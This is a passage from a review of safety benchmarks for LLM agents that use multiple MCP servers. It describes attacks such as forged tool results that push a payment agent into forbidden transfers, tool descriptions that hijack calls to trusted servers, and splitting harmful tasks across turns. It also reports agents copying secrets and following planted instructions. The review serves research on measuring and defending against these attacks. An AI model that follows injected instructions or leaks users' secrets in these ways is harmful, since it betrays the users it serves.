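| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 47.6 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 34.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 32.3 |

The comparison favours STING, because it gets five strategies and the single prompt gets one attempt. The five-strategy scores for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.1 are close to their single-prompt scores, given a margin of error of around six points. But extra attempts are unlikely to explain the whole increase for Qwen3-Next and DeepSeek. X-Teaming, an automated attacker designed for chatbots, also had five strategies and scored lower than the single prompt for all five models, so the quality of the strategies matters as well as their number.

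The number of attempts can also change which defence looks best. In STAC's tests of GPT-4.1, instructions to weigh harms against benefits before each tool call lowered the first-attempt ASR from 87.4% to 58.6%, while ToolShield lowered it only to 68.5%. After three attempts, however, the ASR was 86.7% with the instructions and 78.1% with ToolShield.

The agent may also deal with several people. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2026) provides more than 350 multi-turn tasks with multiple users, some well-meaning and some hostile. The agent works with a real browser, command line, file system and messaging platform. Across seven models, the agents behaved unsafely in 49% (Claude Sonnet 4) to 73% (o3-mini) of the tasks the researchers class as safety-vulnerable.

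Li, Yu and colleagues point out that OpenAgentSafety's harmful tasks state the full objective at the start, and that later turns may add persuasion by simulated people. These tasks test whether an agent gives in to pressure when the goal is already clear, while MT-AgentRisk tests whether it recognises a goal that nobody has stated openly. They drew MT-AgentRisk's 140 command-line and file-system tasks from OpenAgentSafety, so the two benchmarks cover some of the same subjects.

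### When one technique accounts for the increase

If long conversations make only one kind of attack more effective, an average across all attacks can suggest that they help attacks in general. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) gives an example. In a public competition with $6,500 in prizes, people tried to persuade an AI payment agent at a simulated bank to send money to recipients that its policy didn't allow. Uchibeke later replayed 4,371 of their attacks against 14 models, both with only the attacker's final message and with all of the attacker's messages in order.

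For the three policy levels that allowed payments only to approved recipients, the table shows how many runs ended with a payment to someone else.

| Type of attack | Final message only | All messages |
|---|---|---|
| Fake structured data, including forged tool results | 1 of 2,184 | 112 of 2,183 |
| Claims of authority | 5 of 18,885 | 13 of 17,666 |
| Direct requests for a transfer | 1 of 13,188 | 3 of 12,730 |
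| All other types | 3 of 5,067 | 2 of 4,939 |
| Total | 10 of 39,324 | 130 of 37,518 |

With all messages included, the rate of forbidden payments was about 14 times as high, though only 0.35%. The first row accounts for 111 of the 120 additional payments. Without that row, the number of forbidden payments rises from 9 to 18, which is too few to show much about the other techniques.

Nearly all the payments in that row came from one trick, in which attackers wrote text that looked like the output of a recipient-checking tool, as if the check had already taken place. The 103 attempts of this kind came from eight competition sessions and led to 111 forbidden payments by seven of the 14 models. Because so many attempts came from the same few people, they are much weaker evidence than 103 independently invented attacks would be.

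Of these studies, the replay comes closest to testing the same request with and without earlier turns, since the final message is identical. But the earlier messages can contain the attack itself. The number of runs suggests that only 38 of the 103 attempts had the forged tool result in the final message. For the other 65, sending only the final message would have removed the forgery. Much of the difference may therefore be due to the forgery's presence and be weak evidence of whether a long conversation weakens an agent.

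Uchibeke founded the company whose payment check the study also evaluates. The figures above come from runs without that check, and most of the data are public. With the check, there were no forbidden payments in 69,297 runs at the same policy levels. Like the hardened email server in *MCP Pitfall Lab*, the check accepts only approved recipients, so a forged tool result can't change who can be paid. This works well when a rule about a single action can prevent the harm. The compressed-file example has no equivalent of a list of approved recipients, because the danger of the last deletion depends on the two steps before it.

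### More turns give more chances to fail

Risk builds up over user turns just as it does over repeated attacks. If an agent has an independent 5% chance of doing something unsafe in each turn, the probability of at least one unsafe action in ten turns is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

A benchmark that compared single-turn and ten-turn conversations would show the risk rising from 5% to 40%, even though the agent was just as careful in the tenth turn as in the first. Anyone using the agent for ten turns would face that higher risk, but it would result from greater exposure and wouldn't be evidence that the earlier conversation had weakened the agent's judgement.

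How exposure affects a benchmark depends on what counts as a successful attack.

| Benchmark | What counts | Effect of more turns or attempts |
|---|---|---|
| APort Vault | A forbidden payment in any turn | More chances for the attack to succeed |
| STING | The best result from up to ten strategies | More chances for the attack to succeed |
| STAC | Success within three attempts | More chances for the attack to succeed |
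| Boiling the Frog | An unsafe file after a risky request | Little effect, since most risky chains contain one such request |
| MT-AgentRisk | Completion of the whole harmful task | More chances for the agent to refuse |

In MT-AgentRisk, greater exposure gives the agent more chances to refuse. If an agent had an independent 5% chance of refusing each message, it would get through ten messages without refusing only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. Longer sequences should therefore lower the ASR, unless the individual messages arouse less suspicion. The ASR rose, so exposure can't explain the result, but the change in wording still can.

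Li, Yu and colleagues also tested longer sequences, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 70 tasks. Splitting the tasks into ever smaller parts raised the ASR from 14.3% to 58.6% at ten turns. Keeping the original messages and inserting simple, unrelated tasks between them also raised the ASR, but by less. The filler tasks add no harmful requests, so this is some evidence that a longer context can itself make attacks more likely to succeed, though it comes from a single model.

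A controlled experiment could separate the effects of exposure and context. Researchers would keep the final risky request word for word the same and randomly assign each run to one of three histories:

- no earlier turns
- harmless, unrelated work of the same length as the benchmark's lead-up
- the benchmark's actual lead-up

The files would have to start in the same state in all three conditions, including any changes the lead-up would have made. Otherwise, a request to delete old archives might be harmless in one condition and destructive in another. The request would also have to make sense without the conversation, so "do the same for the others" wouldn't work.

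The test would score only the response to the final request and use the same number of attempts in each condition. If *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates, in the order of the list, then *p*₁ − *p*₀ measures the effect of a longer conversation and *p*₂ − *p*₁ measures the effect of the content of the earlier turns. Detecting an increase from 20% to 30% with 80% probability would take about 300 independent runs per condition, roughly twice the number of risky requests per model in Boiling the Frog.

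This design doesn't suit split tasks, where the final message may contain only a fragment of the harm. For those, researchers could put all the messages, unchanged, into a single user turn and compare how often the agent refuses with how often it refuses when they are sent one at a time. If the agent refused the combined version much more often, the spread over turns would be responsible, because the wording would be the same. If it refused both equally often, the disguise would more likely explain the increase that MT-AgentRisk found.

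## Data and instructions that cross from one server to another

Harm can spread across servers as well as user turns. Within a single turn, an agent connected to several servers may read from one and act on another. Text from one server can therefore influence the agent's calls to another, and the agent can send data from one server to another. Both happen through the model's shared context, so the servers don't need to be connected to each other.

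### How the two flows work

Suppose Alice's agent uses a trusted mail server and a second server that an attacker runs. In cross-server tool shadowing, the attacker writes a tool description on the second server that instructs the agent to send Alice's email to the attacker's address. The agent never has to call the attacker's tool, because it can send the email with the mail server's own send tool, which works as its developer intended. *MCP-38* lists a version that is harder to notice, in which the agent sends the email to the right person but adds the attacker as a hidden recipient.

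Revoking only the attacker's server doesn't stop the attack once the host has loaded that server's descriptions, because the harmful call goes to the trusted server. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves this in a simplified formal model.

*Les Dissonances* (Li, Liao and Cui, 2025) showed that a malicious tool can also get agents to call it when they use a legitimate one. A YouTube search tool in LangChain, a library for building agents, expects a list containing the search terms and a number of results. The researchers wrote a tool described as preparing this list, and agents called it just before searching. If the query mentioned a certain presidential candidate, the tool replaced it with a search for that candidate's scandals. The researchers tested 66 tools from LangChain and a similar library, LlamaIndex, and could hijack the agent's use of at least 75% of them.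 These tools weren't MCP servers, but the attack works through tool descriptions, which MCP also uses.

Data can cross between servers without any hostile text. In an example from *ToolGuardian* (2026), an agent reads sensitive records with a database tool and then updates a project on GitHub. Together, the two tools can publish the records, but a reviewer who examines each tool separately would approve both, because the database tool can't send anything outside and the GitHub tool can't read the database.

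The maintainers of MCP reach the same conclusion in a post on tool annotations, the hints a server gives about how its tools behave (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They argue that risk depends on the whole session, not on any single server. Whether a tool that searches emails is safe, for example, depends on what else the agent can do. The post cites a demonstrated attack that combined a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool for running code on the user's computer.

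### Why checking each call alone misses both

Many safeguards approve or block a tool call based on the tool's name and arguments. In the shadowing example, the call is a well-formed request to a trusted mail server. The address is wrong only because Alice asked for a different one, and her request isn't part of the call.

For data, let *r*ᵢ be the result of call *i* to server A, and let *q*ⱼ be the arguments of a later call *j* to server B. A secret *k* has crossed between the servers if

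*k* ∈ *r*ᵢ and *k* ∈ *q*ⱼ, where *i* < *j* and A ≠ B.

A check on call *j* has access to *q*ⱼ but not to *r*ᵢ. It might still detect a password by its format, but it can't determine where the password came from or whether it belongs on server B.

Some benchmarks miss harms that arise only from a combination of tool calls. *Mind the GAP* (2026) scores each call separately and acknowledges that this excludes such harms. For example, an agent might make permitted queries to a patient list and a medication database, then combine the answers into restricted information.

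Giving the check more of the history only partly helps. The guard in *StepGuard* (2026) examines each proposed call together with the context before the host executes it, but 17.5% of its misses involved risks that built up over several steps. A cruder approach restricts what an agent may send after it has read anything sensitive. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) tested such session-wide limits on real MCP services. The limits stopped the forbidden copies but also blocked an unrelated note and a legitimate copy to a private destination.

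### Secrets that cross without an attacker

According to *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in LLM agents, leaks that arise from combining steps are among the risks that benchmarks cover least. *MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is one benchmark that covers them, and it measures how often agents copy secrets to new places during ordinary work. All of its servers are trustworthy, and nobody tries to mislead the agent.

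The agent has eight servers: a file system, the version-control system Git, a memory store, an SQLite database, a web fetcher, a clock, a command line and a browser. The researchers placed canaries in three of the workspace's 39 files, in the database, in the memory store and on internal web pages. A canary is a unique fake secret, such as a made-up payment key, that software can trace by searching for its exact text. If an agent reads a canary and later includes it in a file, a database entry or a shell command, the software flags the run.

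Of the 147 tasks, 108 cover nine data paths (12 tasks each), such as from a web page to a local file or from a configuration file to a script. Another 27 have wording that doesn't direct the agent towards sensitive files, and 12 are harmless controls. The researchers ran the tasks in up to seven versions of the workspace, which gave 723 runs per model and 3,615 across the five models.

#### Required copies and violations

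A run can be flagged even when the agent made no mistake. If a user asks the agent to copy a whole project to a new folder, and the project contains a password file, an agent that follows the request will copy the password. But if the user asks for a handover document for a colleague, the agent can describe the project without including the password.

Li, Sun and colleagues therefore divided the tasks before running any of them. A task requires copying a secret if three conditions hold:

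- The prompt asks for a literal transfer, for example by saying "copy everything" or "export all".
- The secrets are an inseparable part of the requested material.
- An agent that replaced them with placeholders would fail to follow the instruction.

A copied secret counts as a violation unless the task requires the copy. When the task does require it, the agent could avoid copying the secret only by disobeying the user, so only violations reflect the agent's judgement. Required copies can still be dangerous, but the remedy is to change permissions or what the user asks for.

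For GPT-5.4, the software flagged 90 of the 351 runs on tasks in the three main versions of the workspace, excluding the harmless controls. It flagged 51 of the 63 runs that required copying (81.0%) and 39 of the 288 others, a violation rate of 13.5%. The table shows the results for all five models. Its last column gives the share of all runs in these workspaces, including controls, in which the agent completed the task.

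| Model | Secret copied when the task required it | Secret copied when it did not (violations) | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 71.4% | 11.5% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 13.5% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 27.1% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 84.1% | 36.5% | 71.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 88.9% | 41.3% | 92.2% |

MiniMax-M2.7 completed the most tasks and committed the most violations, while GPT-5.2 completed the second most tasks and committed the fewest violations. Agents that complete many tasks can evidently be either careful or careless with secrets.

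What counts as a violation is sometimes debatable. In one task, the user asks the agent to update a database to match a team directory on a web page. GPT-5.4 copied two access keys from the page into the database, which counts as a violation, although matching the directory could well mean copying the keys. In another task, GPT-5.4 put the administrator's email address in a status report in all three runs. That also counts as a violation, but it is much less serious than leaking a key.

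The researchers put a task in the violation group if its prompt contains no word such as "copy" or "export". They accept that this classification makes the violation rate an upper bound. Two outside annotators later applied the same rules and agreed with each other on 138 of the 147 tasks, so the rules are fairly clear, even if one disagrees with them.

#### Violations depend on where the data comes from

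The nine data paths produced very different results for GPT-5.4. Each had 39 runs.

| Data path | All copied secrets | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Web page to local file, database or memory | 74.4% | 14 of 21 |
| Several systems in sequence | 46.2% | 3 of 24 |
| File to file | 30.8% | 0 of 18 |
| Database to file or memory | 28.2% | 5 of 33 |
| Configuration file to script | 20.5% | 8 of 39 |
| Git history to file | 15.4% | 3 of 36 |
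| File or database to shell command | 12.8% | 5 of 39 |
| File to document | 2.6% | 1 of 39 |
| Secrets met by chance during other work | 0.0% | 0 of 39 |

The file-to-file row has the third-highest overall rate but no violations, because GPT-5.4 copied secrets between files only when the task required it.

Web pages had the highest rate of copied secrets for all five models. Li, Sun and colleagues suggest this is because a page mixes secrets with ordinary content. An agent can query a database for names and roles without requesting the column of keys, but it receives a web page whole and has to remove the keys itself. GPT-5.4's 14 violations on this path come from at most six different tasks, so they show a clear weakness but don't measure its size precisely.

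Across all five language models, the data path predicted violations better than the choice of model did. The path alone accounted for 62.2% of the full statistical model's improvement in fit, and the choice of language model alone accounted for 32.0%. These percentages depend on which paths and models the researchers included. Every model would have a lower violation rate on a benchmark with fewer browser tasks.

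The results are also less specific to multi-server agents than the benchmark's name suggests, because some flagged runs may involve only one server. For example, an agent can copy a password from one folder to another using only the file server. A stricter signal in the software marks runs in which the agent read a secret from one server and wrote it through another. Across the five models, this signal appeared in about half of the flagged runs in the main workspaces (332 of 642), and for GPT-5.4 it appeared in 51 of 90. The published counts don't show how many of these runs were on tasks that required copying, so the violation rate for strictly cross-server flows is unknown. MCPHunt also doesn't vary the number of servers, so it can't show whether leaks are more common with more servers.

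#### What the controls rule out

In the "benign" version of the workspace, the secrets are recognisable test keys. The published leak rate for this version is 0% because the researchers' software labels every run safe by rule, even if it finds copied test keys. The figure therefore doesn't show that the detector avoids false alarms.

A second control replaces the canaries with other realistic values. On the same 108 tasks, GPT-5.4 copied secrets in 28 runs (25.9%) with the original values and 22 (20.4%) with the replacements, so leaks don't depend on one particular set of strings. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15), but this doesn't prove that the two rates are equal. Both sets look like real credentials, so the comparison doesn't show whether agents would handle obvious placeholders differently.

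The detector flagged none of the 81 GPT-5.4 runs that used the replacement values on the 27 tasks that don't point towards sensitive files. Unlike the benign result, this zero was measured, and it shows that having secrets in the workspace isn't enough to trigger the detector.

Exact matching misses secrets that the agent encodes, summarises or paraphrases. To estimate how much this matters, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 read 150 runs in which an agent had read sensitive data but exact matching had found no leak. It flagged 12 (8.0%). None of the 12 contained a complete secret; four contained fragments, and eight only named the type of secret or its location. A single AI judge can make mistakes, but the check suggests that exact matching misses few complete credentials.

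Exact matching can miss private information that an agent infers rather than copies. For example, an agent could infer a person's illness from a calendar and a pharmacy receipt. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tests for this kind of inference in agents' final answers, also without an attacker.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally*, analysed the code of 10,655 real MCP servers and found that 1,317 of them (12.4%) risked leaking secrets. Some of these only write secrets to local logs, so the share that passes them to the model is probably lower.

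#### A prompt that nearly eliminated violations

Li, Sun and colleagues tested three additions to GPT-5.4's instructions. The first was a short reminder about privacy. The second named kinds of secrets and told the agent to remove them from its output. The third and most detailed also explained the risk of moving data between systems and gave examples of safe reports. The researchers collected new runs for this comparison, including a new baseline.

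| Instructions | Violations | All copied secrets | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 13.9% | 22.9% | 79.4% |
| General reminder | 8.1% | 16.8% | 79.3% |
| Specific rules | 1.4% | 4.7% | 79.0% |
| Detailed explanation with examples | 0.3% | 2.3% | 80.5% |

The detailed prompt reduced violations from 40 to 1 in 288 runs, and agents completed as many tasks as before. But it also reduced the copying of secrets in tasks that required it, from 48 to 8 of 60 runs. Under the researchers' definition, an agent that removes secrets in these tasks hasn't followed the user's instruction. The completion measure didn't detect this because it checks that the agent read the source and produced the requested file, not that the contents are complete. A backup with its passwords removed could therefore count as a success.

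The result is also specific to GPT-5.4. In a smaller comparison that counted all copied secrets, the detailed prompt lowered the rate from 47.2% to 12.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 50.9% to 26.9% for MiniMax-M2.7. The short reminder had no effect on DeepSeek.

A guard outside the model could avoid relying on the model to follow instructions. The researchers tried one that tracks secrets the agent has read and blocks them in later writes. In 39 paired runs of browser tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it lowered the share of runs with a leak from 79.5% to 51.3%, with no clear change in task completion. An earlier version of the paper reported that such a guard eliminated unsafe writes for four of the five models, but the researchers have withdrawn that claim because they found nothing that reproduces it.

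### One compromised server among several

Maloyan and Namiot varied the number of servers while an attacker controlled one of them. The attack success rate rose from 47.8% with one server to 78.3% with five. The "cascade rate" is how often the attack also compromised the agent's work on other servers.

| Servers | ASR | Cascade rate | ASR if each added server gives a further 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
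| 1 | 47.8% | not applicable | 47.8% |
| 2 | 58.4% | 34.2% | 58.2% |
| 3 | 67.1% | 51.8% | 66.6% |
| 5 | 78.3% | 72.4% | 78.6% |

The last column comes from a simple calculation. Suppose an attack fails against one server 52.2% of the time, and each added server gives the attacker another independent chance of 20%. The success rate with *n* servers is then

1 − 0.522 × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹.

This matches the published figures to within half a percentage point. Four data points can't establish how the attack works, but they are consistent with more servers giving the attacker more targets, without the agent becoming any less careful with each server.

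Maloyan and Namiot used a largely artificial setting, wrapping tool functions from existing benchmarks such as InjecAgent and AgentDojo as MCP servers. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which are now several generations old. The paper reports 847 attack scenarios in total but not the number of runs for each server count, so readers can't calculate a margin of error for the increase.

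The paper also does not establish that the tasks were equally difficult. The researchers kept tools, attack texts and network delays the same when they compared MCP with direct function calls, but they describe no such controls for comparing different numbers of servers. A task that uses five servers may take more steps than a task that uses one, and each step gives the attack another chance to work.

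The type of attack may also have changed, since a cross-server attack is impossible with only one server. The 47.8% in the single-server row is identical to the paper's overall rate for instructions hidden in retrieved data, while the paper's rate for cross-server attacks is 61.3%. Part of the rise could therefore reflect a switch from one kind of attack to another.

To keep difficulty constant, researchers could use the same task and hostile server throughout and add only servers that the task doesn't need. *GatewayBench* (2026) did something similar without an attacker, keeping a set of tasks from real MCP servers and increasing the number of irrelevant tools from 158 to 358. Task completion hardly changed (44.7% and 43.7%) with one gateway, a program between the agent and its servers. That gateway shows the model only the tools it searches for, so the additional tools never entered the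 context. An attack through tool descriptions might likewise depend more on how many descriptions the host loads than on how many servers the user has installed.

Maloyan and Namiot also measured the effect of separating the servers. With no restrictions, cross-server attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time and agents completed 94.2% of tasks. Asking the user before data moved between servers lowered attack success to 31.7% and task completion to 87.4%. Blocking all such movement lowered them to 8.7% and 61.8%.

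AttestMCP, the paper's proposed extension to the protocol, asks the user by default. Yet the paper reports an 8.7% attack rate for it, which matches the result for blocking everything. If the figure comes from blocking everything, the corresponding completion rate is 61.8%, not the 87.4% the paper uses to show how much its defence reduces task completion.

An instruction never to pass data between servers without confirmation reduced cross-server attacks only to 47.2%. The prompts in MCPHunt worked much better, but MCPHunt tested them on newer models and without hostile text.

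### When a local deviation changes the outcome

An attack may succeed at one point in a task and still have no effect on the result. In *Agent-Canary-Mas*, Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens when several agents work together. They built 975 pairs of tasks in areas such as finance, healthcare and travel. The two tasks in a pair have the same goal, tools and starting data, but in one, a participant misuses something it is allowed to control, such as its own description.

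In one example, a coordinating agent must check whether a batch of payments has been approved. A malicious service changes its own description so that the coordinator asks it instead of the proper source (the local deviation). A second agent may then trust the false answer and prepare the payments, or check the evidence and keep them on hold.

Liu and colleagues report the ASR, which is the share of completed pairs in which the local deviation occurs, and the conversion rate, which is the share of those deviations that change the final outcome. They ran the tasks with three models and three protocols for communication between agents: Agent2Agent (A2A), the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) and the Bot Coordination Service (BCS). The table shows the range across the three models for four combinations.

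| Attack | Protocol | Local ASR | Conversion to a changed outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| False authority in delivered content | A2A | 98.1–99.9% | 88.9–91.7% |
| False authority in delivered content | ANP | 89.1–97.3% | 7.1–19.4% |
| Messages sent to the wrong participant | ANP | 56.7–66.7% | 92.7–100% |
| Messages sent to the wrong participant | BCS | 48.3–66.7% | 100% |

Ranking these attacks by local rate alone would misstate which ones change the outcome most often. With GLM-5.2 on ANP, misleading content got through 97.3% of the time but changed the outcome in only about 7% of completed pairs. Misdirected messages got through less often, at 66.7%, but changed the outcome every time. Later agents often questioned a dubious claim or asked for evidence, and some wrote their own scripts to check it, but they rarely corrected a message that had gone to the wrong place.

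These conversion rates may be inaccurate because the same model ran the agents and judged ambiguous outcomes, so it could have made the same mistakes in both roles. The study also didn't vary the number of later stages, so it doesn't show that longer tasks give better protection.

The percentages don't carry over to a single agent with several MCP servers. Each task in this study had between 3 and 11 participants, with separate workspaces, roles and views of the conversation, so an agent that received a false claim could judge it afresh. With a single agent, the hostile text stays in the context the model uses to plan its next call, and any second check comes from the same model, which may already have accepted the claim. A server can still refuse the call, but most servers don't have the user's request to check it against.

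The method does carry over to tests of a single agent. Such a test could record separately whether one server's text changed a call to another server, and whether that call changed the user's files, payments or messages. If the agent looks up the wrong company but notices before it writes the report, the changed call has done little harm. But if the agent sends a password to a hostile server, it can't get the password back. In MCPHunt, a leaked secret usually goes to another file or database on the user's own system, and the harm depends on who else can read it there.

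## Scoring unsafe actions

A benchmark can score an attack at several points, and the attack success rate (ASR) depends on which one its designer chose. For example, an agent that has to send an invoice to accounting may find a planted instruction to forward the payroll file to an outside address. The benchmark could count the attack as successful when the model says it will forward the file, when it outputs the tool call, when the host executes the call, when the mailbox changes as a result, or when someone eventually suffers harm.

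### From intention to harm

Suppose researchers run the payroll case 100 times. The rates in this table are invented.

| Point | What counts as a successful attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | The model writes that it will forward the payroll file | 50% |
| Call | The model outputs a call that sends the file to the outsider | 60% |
| Execution | The host passes the call on and the mail server accepts it | 40% |
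| State | A message with the file attached is in the outgoing mail | 35% |
| Harm | The outsider misuses the data | 10% |

The rate rises from the first row to the second because in ten runs the model made the call without announcing it. The host then blocked 20 calls, and five messages went out without the attachment because the model gave the wrong file path. A run in which the host blocked the call counts as a successful attack in the first two rows and a failed one in the other three.

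The call rate mostly reflects the model's judgement, so it is more useful to a company that wants to run the same model in a different host, which may not block any calls. The state rate reflects the model, host and servers together, so it is more useful to someone deciding whether to install the tested product.

An agent's stated intention is the weakest evidence of whether it acted unsafely. In some runs of Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, for example, Claude Sonnet 5 identified an attack but still sent the data. Feng and colleagues criticise evaluations that treat an unsafe request, an attempted action or a statement of intent as if the harm had occurred. Their testing system, VERA, counts a violation only if executed actions and their visible effects confirm it. It also ignores the model's internal reasoning, which most deployed agent programs don't expose.

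Few benchmarks test for actual harm, because their designers don't want to hurt anyone. Zhang and colleagues describe one attack in MSB as gaining remote control. The agent is told to write a login key into a text file, and the attack succeeds if the key is there afterwards. On a real computer, a key gives access only if it is in the file that lists authorised keys, so this change wouldn't let anyone in. A successful attack shows that the agent will write an attacker's text where the attacker tells it to. But an agent might be more careful with the real key file, so the attack success rate doesn't estimate how often an attacker would gain access.

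In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity. They liken some published comparisons to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. Their examples are jailbreaks (prompts that get a chatbot to comply with harmful requests), but comparing one benchmark's call rate with another's state rate is the same kind of mistake.

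### Combining several runs of one case

The ASR also depends on how a benchmark combines repeated runs. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported success rates of 89% for one jailbreak method and 31% for another. The first method had 392 attempts per harmful request and needed only one success, while the second had a single scored attempt. In their own test of Llama 2 7B, repeating each request 50 times without a jailbreak, with the model's randomness set high, produced at least one harmful answer for 83% of requests.

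Zong and colleagues ran each MCP-SafetyBench case three times. Their published rates all correspond to whole numbers of cases, though, so some rule must have turned three runs into one result. Their definition of the ASR doesn't say which rule. If an attack has an independent 20% chance in each run, the possible rules give very different rates:

- The average over all runs is 20%.
- At least one success in three runs has a probability of 48.8%.
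- At least two successes have a probability of 10.4%.
- Three successes have a probability of 0.8%.

The same rule presumably applied to all 13 models, so comparisons within the benchmark are less affected than comparisons with other benchmarks.

### Execution errors and refusals

An attack can fail because the agent refuses or because something breaks. In MCPSecBench, Yang and colleagues therefore record three outcomes: success, refusal and execution error. They report

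ASR = successes / all attempts

and

refusal rate = refusals / all attempts.

The remaining attempts are execution errors, such as a missing file that stops an attack the agent was willing to carry out.

In one of their tests, the user asked the agent to process a text file that contained a malicious instruction. The researchers report that all three products tried to follow the instruction, but that many attempts failed because of wrong file paths. The table shows their rates as numbers of runs, on the assumption that every error followed an attempt.

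| Product | Tried to follow the instruction | Succeeded | Execution error | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | 13 of 15 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Cursor | 15 of 15 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 15 of 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |

OpenAI's platform tried to follow the instruction every time, and Claude Desktop was the only product that ever refused. Yet OpenAI's platform looks safest by attack success rate (ASR), and Claude Desktop looks least safe. All 15 of OpenAI's errors could have been successes if the file path had been correct.

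Errors can also hide the effect of a defence. When Yang and colleagues added a guard model to OpenAI's platform, the ASR in this test stayed at 0%, but refusals rose from 0 to 14 of 15. In another test, which exploited a faulty server, the guard raised refusals from 0 to 12 of 15, but successful attacks also rose, from 0 to 2. Judging by the ASR alone, the guard would seem to have done nothing in the first test and made things worse in the second.

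Leaving errors out of the calculation doesn't solve the problem, because Claude Desktop's ASR in the text-file test would then be 5 of 7, or 71%, and OpenAI's platform would have no runs left to score. Reporting all three outcomes avoids this, but only if the labels are right. In the tool-shadowing test, the benchmark recorded refusals for Cursor although a limit on tool use had stopped the attack.

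### Logs, states and AI judges

Benchmarks use three main kinds of scorer, and each makes characteristic mistakes.

| Scorer | What it examines | What it can miss | What can cause a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern check | The log of messages and tool calls | An unsafe action in an unexpected form | An agent that quotes the attack in a warning |
| State comparison | Files, processes or accounts before and after | Data that the agent read or sent without changing anything locally | Another program that changed the same file |
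| AI judge | The text that the designers give it | A harmful call in a long log | A refusal with unusual wording |

Zong and colleagues wrote detectors that search the log for signs of particular attacks, such as a changed parameter, an injected command or a repeated request. Like canary matching, these checks take little compute and give the same result every time for the same log. They work well if the designers can predict what the unsafe call will look like, but an attacker's command may have many equivalent forms, and a detector that matches only one will record the others as safe.

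Zhang and colleagues score most attacks in MSB by comparing workspace states, but they check the log when a tool asks for the language model's name, because passing a name to a tool doesn't change the workspace. Their state checks can also be narrow. An attack that changes a phone number in a file counts as successful only if the new number is exactly 0123456789, so an agent that damaged the record in some other way would count as having resisted.

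A log may also be wrong about what happened. A tool can report that it sent a message when the mail server in fact rejected it. VERA's software sits between the agent and its tools, and records both the true result of each call and the possibly altered version that the agent received. Feng and colleagues write the final verdict as

*y* = *V*(τ, *s*_T),

where τ is the trajectory, *s*_T is the state of the environment at the end, and *y* is 1 if the program *V* finds a violation and 0 if it doesn't. Using both sources lets the program detect a leaked file in the log and a deleted one in the final state. It can still miss a change that the agent made and then reversed, unless the designers thought to look for it in the log.

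Rule-based checks need testing as well. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that use skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and other files for a particular kind of task. It hides 155 attacks in these packages and the surrounding files, while the user's request is harmless. Each case has its own program that checks for evidence of the unsafe behaviour, such as leaked text in a finished document. Three experts reviewed every case. Two AI models then judged whether each program checked for the right evidence. One approved 87.1% of the programs and the other 95.5%. The models may have wrongly rejected some programs, but a fixed rule can evidently give consistent results that are wrong.

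An AI judge can recognise harm that its designers didn't describe in advance. Yang and colleagues use one in MCPSecBench because they test finished products through their graphical interfaces. The judge compares the product's visible response with the outcome the attacker wanted. This works for products whose internal logs aren't available, but the judge could miss an action that never appears in the response.

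### How a judge's mistakes change the ASR

Let α be the true attack success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that it recognises, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly calls successful. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected result is

observed ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

Suppose the true attack success rate α is 10%, and the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1. In 100 runs, the judge flags 9 of the 10 successful attacks, but also 9 of the 90 failed ones. The reported ASR is therefore 18%, nearly twice the true rate, and half of the reported successes are failed attacks.

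The size of the error depends on the true rate. With the same judge, the results are as follows.

| True ASR | Observed ASR | False alarms among reported successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.8% | 92% |
| 10% | 18.0% | 50% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 10% |
| 90% | 82.0% | 1% |

A judge's misses and false positives cancel out when the attack success rate is 50%, but at 1%, almost all of the measured rate comes from the judge's mistakes. A judge that was adequate when half of all attacks succeeded is therefore unsuitable for recent models with rates below 1%, unless the judge's false positive rate is much lower than the attack success rate.

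If the error rates are known, researchers can correct the result:

α = (observed ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the first example, this gives (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 10%. To estimate the error rates, people have to check a sample of runs, including some that the judge labeled safe, because checking only the runs labeled unsafe would reveal false alarms but not misses.

The judge's error rates may also differ between agents. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true ASR of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time about each. The observed ASRs are 46% and 60%, so two equally safe systems seem to differ by 14 points. The formula implies a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 for the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 for the second. The judge therefore misses more successful attacks on the first system and raises more false alarms about the second.

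Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case in which Claude 2.1 had an unusual way of responding safely, which both a rule-based judge and a GPT-4-based judge often mistook for compliance. The judges rarely made this mistake with other models. Tool-using agents could cause similar problems if, for instance, some describe a suspicious instruction at length before ignoring it. They recommend that researchers report a judge's error rates separately for every system they compare. A single accuracy figure for the whole benchmark would not reveal the problem.

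### Two labels and four outcomes

Since Zong and colleagues label the task and the attack separately in MCP-SafetyBench, each run has one of four outcomes.

| | Attack failed | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
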